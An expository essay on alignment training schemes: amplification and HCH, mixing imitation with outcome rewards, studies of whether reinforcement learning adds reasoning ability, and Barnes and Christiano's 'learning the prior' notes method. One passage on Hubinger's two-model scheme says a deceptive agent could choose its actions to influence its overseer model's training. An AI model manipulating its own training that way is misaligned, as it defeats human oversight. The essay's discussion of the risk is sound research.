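
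−α log(1 − x) − βx.

The minimum is at x = 1 − α/β if β is larger than α, and at x = 0 otherwise.

| Weight of reward relative to imitation (β/α) | How often M advises treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 (imitation only) | Never |
| 1 | Never |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| Imitation weight falls to zero | Always |

In this example, a reward with no more weight than imitation has no effect on M's advice, however many patients' outcomes M has learned from. Finishing with pure imitation also removes the reward's effect on that advice, even if M had earlier learned to recommend treatment every time. The reward may still have made training faster. Hubinger suggests that it can give M a richer signal, and that imitation helps when rewards are rare. But he notes that M keeps behaviour it learned from the reward after the final stage only if HCH could produce it too.

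The exception is a question that H passes on to M unchanged. Imitation then does not constrain M's answer, so the earlier reward can determine it. M keeps what it learned from outcomes, but only because H contributes nothing to the answer.

Hubinger's other combined scheme keeps the two kinds of learning in separate models. An agent learns to earn reward while avoiding behaviour that Amp(M) judges to be deceptive or otherwise catastrophic. M learns to imitate Amp(M) and also to give H information that helps H predict what the agent will do and how the environment will respond, so in effect M has to pass on to H what the agent has learned. After training, the researchers discard the agent and use only M.

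If HCH could predict the agent and the environment perfectly, M would end up as HCH even if the prediction task stayed in place until the end of training. But that condition is close to requiring HCH to know everything the agent knows, which looked very hard to do for the Ramanujan-like prover. If the agent recognises serious illness by a pattern that people can't use even with M's help, the researchers lose the pattern when they discard the agent. The agent is also dangerous before it is discarded. Hubinger points out that a deceptive agent could choose its actions to influence M's training.

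### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

An outcome reward has limited use if it only makes M more likely to say things it could already say. Researchers have studied whether this happens in language models trained with verifiable rewards, where a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one or runs tests on its code. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

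Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a base model solves each of ten problems 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves seven of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other three. Training has raised its average score on a single attempt from 5 to 63 per cent. With 100 attempts per problem, however, the base model solves 99.4 per cent of the problems on average, while the trained model solves only 70 per cent.

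In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, the share solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for a base model with 32 billion parameters than for its trained version. In another run, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

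Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They conclude that training made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but did not add new kinds of reasoning.

A later experiment on a smaller model had a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before training, when it always chose its most likely next word, and got right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when it tried each one 64 times with some randomness. The paper also reports that 2,000 more training steps, after progress seemed to have stopped, raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent even when the scoring ignored formatting. It describes this as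 a modest but real gain in reasoning.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason why standard training might stall. A model learns from its own attempts, so it has no success to reinforce on problems it never solves, which are the ones that most need new reasoning. The paper proposes a curriculum, which controls the order in which the model sees problems.

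In other experiments, training has taken models past the boundary that Yue and colleagues found. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) summarises one of these, ProRL, in which prolonged reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities on puzzles with shapes made of letters, where the base model had done badly. *RL Grokking Recipe* itself uses a family of artificial problems that require an unfamiliar strategy. The base model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, but after training in stages it solved all of them.

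Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the clearest account of how a model can gain abilities it did not start with, in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small network from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. At first they trained it only on single steps, such as replacing *ae* with *c* or *bc* with *a*. They then had it reduce long strings to one letter and rewarded it only for reaching the right letter. On the harder problems, the step-by-step solution was too long for the space allowed for an answer.

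The trained network learned to combine steps. It could turn *bae* directly into *a*, skipping the intermediate *bc*, although no training example contained such a move. Combined steps became more common than single steps about 12,500 iterations into training. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the base network solved only 17.5 per cent of a test set, and none of the problems at the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. After training, the network could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

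Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried imitation, training the network to reproduce only its successful attempts. The network improved faster at first but then stopped improving, partly because it had copied invalid steps along with the valid ones. Suppose that four of eight attempts at a problem succeed, and that a particular invalid step occurs in two of the successes and three of the failures. A network that imitates only the successes keeps using the step about half the time, because half of them contain it. The reinforcement learning method compares the successes with the failures, and makes the network less likely to use the step because it is more common in the failures.

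The same effect appeared when Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, was trained to simplify logical circuits. The shortcuts it learned also worked with new variables and on a kind of problem it had never had to solve in training.

These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, who tested particular models after particular training runs and called for longer training and better exploration. Reinforcement learning can give a model strategies that it would almost never have found by repeated sampling. But every valid shortcut in the rewriting experiment is equivalent to a series of basic steps, which a tree of people could carry out one by one. HCH would therefore already have the ability that the network gained, even though the base model lacked it in practice. As with chess, the model's advantage is in what it can do with a fixed amount of computation.

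Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried, which models trained with reinforcement learning had not done in their tests. Imitating a source that knows more can therefore expand what a model can do. In amplification, Amp(M) is supposed to be that stronger source, at least until M reaches HCH.

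Imitation also gives M more guidance per answer than outcomes alone would. The introduction to *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch*, a podcast interview, explains that a language model may write over 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, before it receives a reward, and simple reinforcement learning then has to determine which tokens mattered. AlphaGo's search, by contrast, suggests a better choice at every move, and H's worked answers can guide M in similar detail.

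### Notes on data that nobody has read

Suppose a hospital has a billion records of past patients and wants to use them to assess new ones. If a worker can study 15 records in one call, reading them all takes about 67 million calls, and a tree that saved no results would have to repeat those calls for every question. A network could train on the records directly, but the new patients may differ from the old ones, and nobody would know which patterns the network had learned to use.

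Christiano proposed a method called learning the prior, which would let people benefit from such data without reading it. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, gives a simplified account in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The central step is a search for a set of notes, z, that a person could use to make good predictions. Let D be the old data, where each item x has a known label y. The best notes, z*, are those that maximise

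log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the items in D. P(z) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing any data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who accepts the notes would give to the correct label.

People could not assess every possible z against a billion records, so one model learns to imitate their judgements of plausibility and another learns to imitate their predictions. Both models train again on fresh human judgements as the search moves to new notes. Once the search has found z*, people use those notes to label a sample of the new data, and a final model learns to imitate their labels.

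The method adjusts only the notes, z, to fit the labels in D. It never adjusts a model's predictions to fit them, so anything learned from the data must come through the notes. Barnes shows that this is equivalent to Bayesian updating if P(z) and P(y | x, z) are the person's actual beliefs. The method approximates what a person would conclude after considering all of D.

Her example is recognising breeds of dog. In the old photographs, every husky happens to be standing on snow. Some of the new ones show huskies on grass. Suppose there are 100 old photographs, half of them of huskies and half of greyhounds on grass, and that a person finds the first description below plausible at odds of about one in 1,000 and the second at about one in a million. (The logarithms are natural ones.)

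| Notes z | log P(z) | Fit to 100 photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | −6.9 | −5.1 | −12.0 |
| "If the bottom half of the picture is mostly white, the dog is a husky" | −13.8 | −5.1 | −18.9 |
| No useful notes, so the person guesses | −0.7 | −69.3 | −70.0 |

Either description lets a person give the correct label a probability of 95 per cent, so the photographs provide no basis for choosing between them. The first is chosen because people find it more plausible. When they label the new photographs, they recognise a husky on grass, and the final model learns to do the same. Nothing comparable leads an ordinary network to rely on the dog rather than the snow.

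However, human plausibility has only limited weight in the formula. If the rule about white pixels gave the correct label a probability of 99 per cent instead of 95, it would score higher than the better description once there were 168 photographs. People would then need notes about huskies that fit the data as well as the rule does.

The predictions here depend on the notes, which earn a high score only if people can predict well by using them. One could instead train a network to predict the labels and explain itself, and penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but nothing would force the explanations to match how the network made its predictions.

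### Intuitions that do not fit into notes

A tree with good notes can contain knowledge that none of its members learned from experience. If the records show that two harmless-looking signs together predict a serious illness, the notes can include that rule, and a worker who has never seen a case can apply it. HCH without the records could not have discovered the rule by reasoning.

Much of what an expert learns from cases does not take this form. Barnes thinks the biggest problem with written notes is that language may be unable to convey some kinds of knowledge efficiently. Teaching somebody dog breeds is much easier with examples than with descriptions, and she suspects that written rules may not compete with unconscious pattern recognition. Pictures in the notes would help with dogs, because people are good at seeing. It is much less clear what would help a person follow instructions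 about how proteins fold.

Christiano saw the same limit. He wrote that forecasts based on a few pages of notes would not even match those of a person who had spent years practising on the data. The doctor, likewise, has learned from thousands of patients, and a colleague who reads her best attempt at writing it all down won't see what she sees. If z is a text that one person can read, the parts of her intuition that she can't put into words are still lost, even when D contains every record she learned from.

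An unlimited text could hold this knowledge in another form. Barnes imagines a blind person labeling the photographs from notes, which would have to explain how to find edges and shapes through calculations on individual pixels. A person could follow such instructions without seeing a dog, just as people in the tree can run a network by hand without knowing medicine. But the notes would be extremely long, and following them would take an enormous amount of work.

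Barnes therefore suggests that z could be a neural network with written labels on its parts. One unit might be labelled as responding to ears, and the final unit as responding to huskies. People would take the labels on trust and leave much of the calculation to the network, so z could contain a skill that nobody had put into words. The search would adjust the network and the labels together, scoring each combination on how plausible people find it and how well it helps them predict.

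A unit labelled "husky" may actually detect snow, and it would do as well on the old photographs as one that detects huskies. People might catch this mistake because they know what a husky looks like and could notice that the unit can fire without any contribution from the ears, tail or coat. In a network that had learned the doctor's skill, they might not know which signs ought to matter. Barnes leaves open whether any set of labels could let people understand a network well enough to use everything it knows. A label such as "this unit responds to serious illness" would give the tree the network's outputs without the reasons for them, so people would have to rely on the network's track record.

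### When the notes are too long to read

In Christiano's fuller version, nobody has to read z, which could be a library of facts, theories and rules of thumb far larger than the model that uses it. If z were a trillion words long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 7,600 years to read it. A model represents z and supplies parts of it on request. Christiano doubts that a model could do this well if z were one continuous text. He prefers a tree of objects, each of which unfolds into slightly simpler ones until a person can read the result.

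People then use amplification or debate to consult the notes. To assess a patient's case, H might ask M what the library contains about a combination of symptoms, or two models might argue over the case and cite short passages. People use the same methods to judge how plausible the notes are. The aim is to answer questions that would otherwise require a tree to work through the whole archive each time.

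This raises the limit on what the tree can know with a realistic budget, since it can draw on far more experience than its members could take in. But people now have to trust z without having seen most of it. Each passage may look reasonable while the whole implies something absurd. One objection to the method is that claims about the world can interact in arbitrarily complicated ways, so people can't judge how plausible z is by rating its passages one at a time. They may only need to judge whether a particular change makes z more or less plausible, which is easier. But they would still depend on M to show them the passages that bear on the change.

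Splitting the notes also brings back the problem from the scene where somebody says *Bravo*. Suppose the doctor's skill corresponds to thousands of weak connections across the library, none of which means much alone. H has to know which passages to ask for and then combine the replies. If M outputs only what the connections add up to, H is again trusting a judgement that nobody in the tree can check by reasoning.

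Whether to accept such a verdict depends partly on safety. A comment under *notes on learning the prior*, a later analysis of Christiano's idea, mentions restricting a model to act only on knowledge that people can interpret. Under that restriction, M could have learned from a billion patients to recognise the illness and still be unable to act on that knowledge if people could not interpret it.
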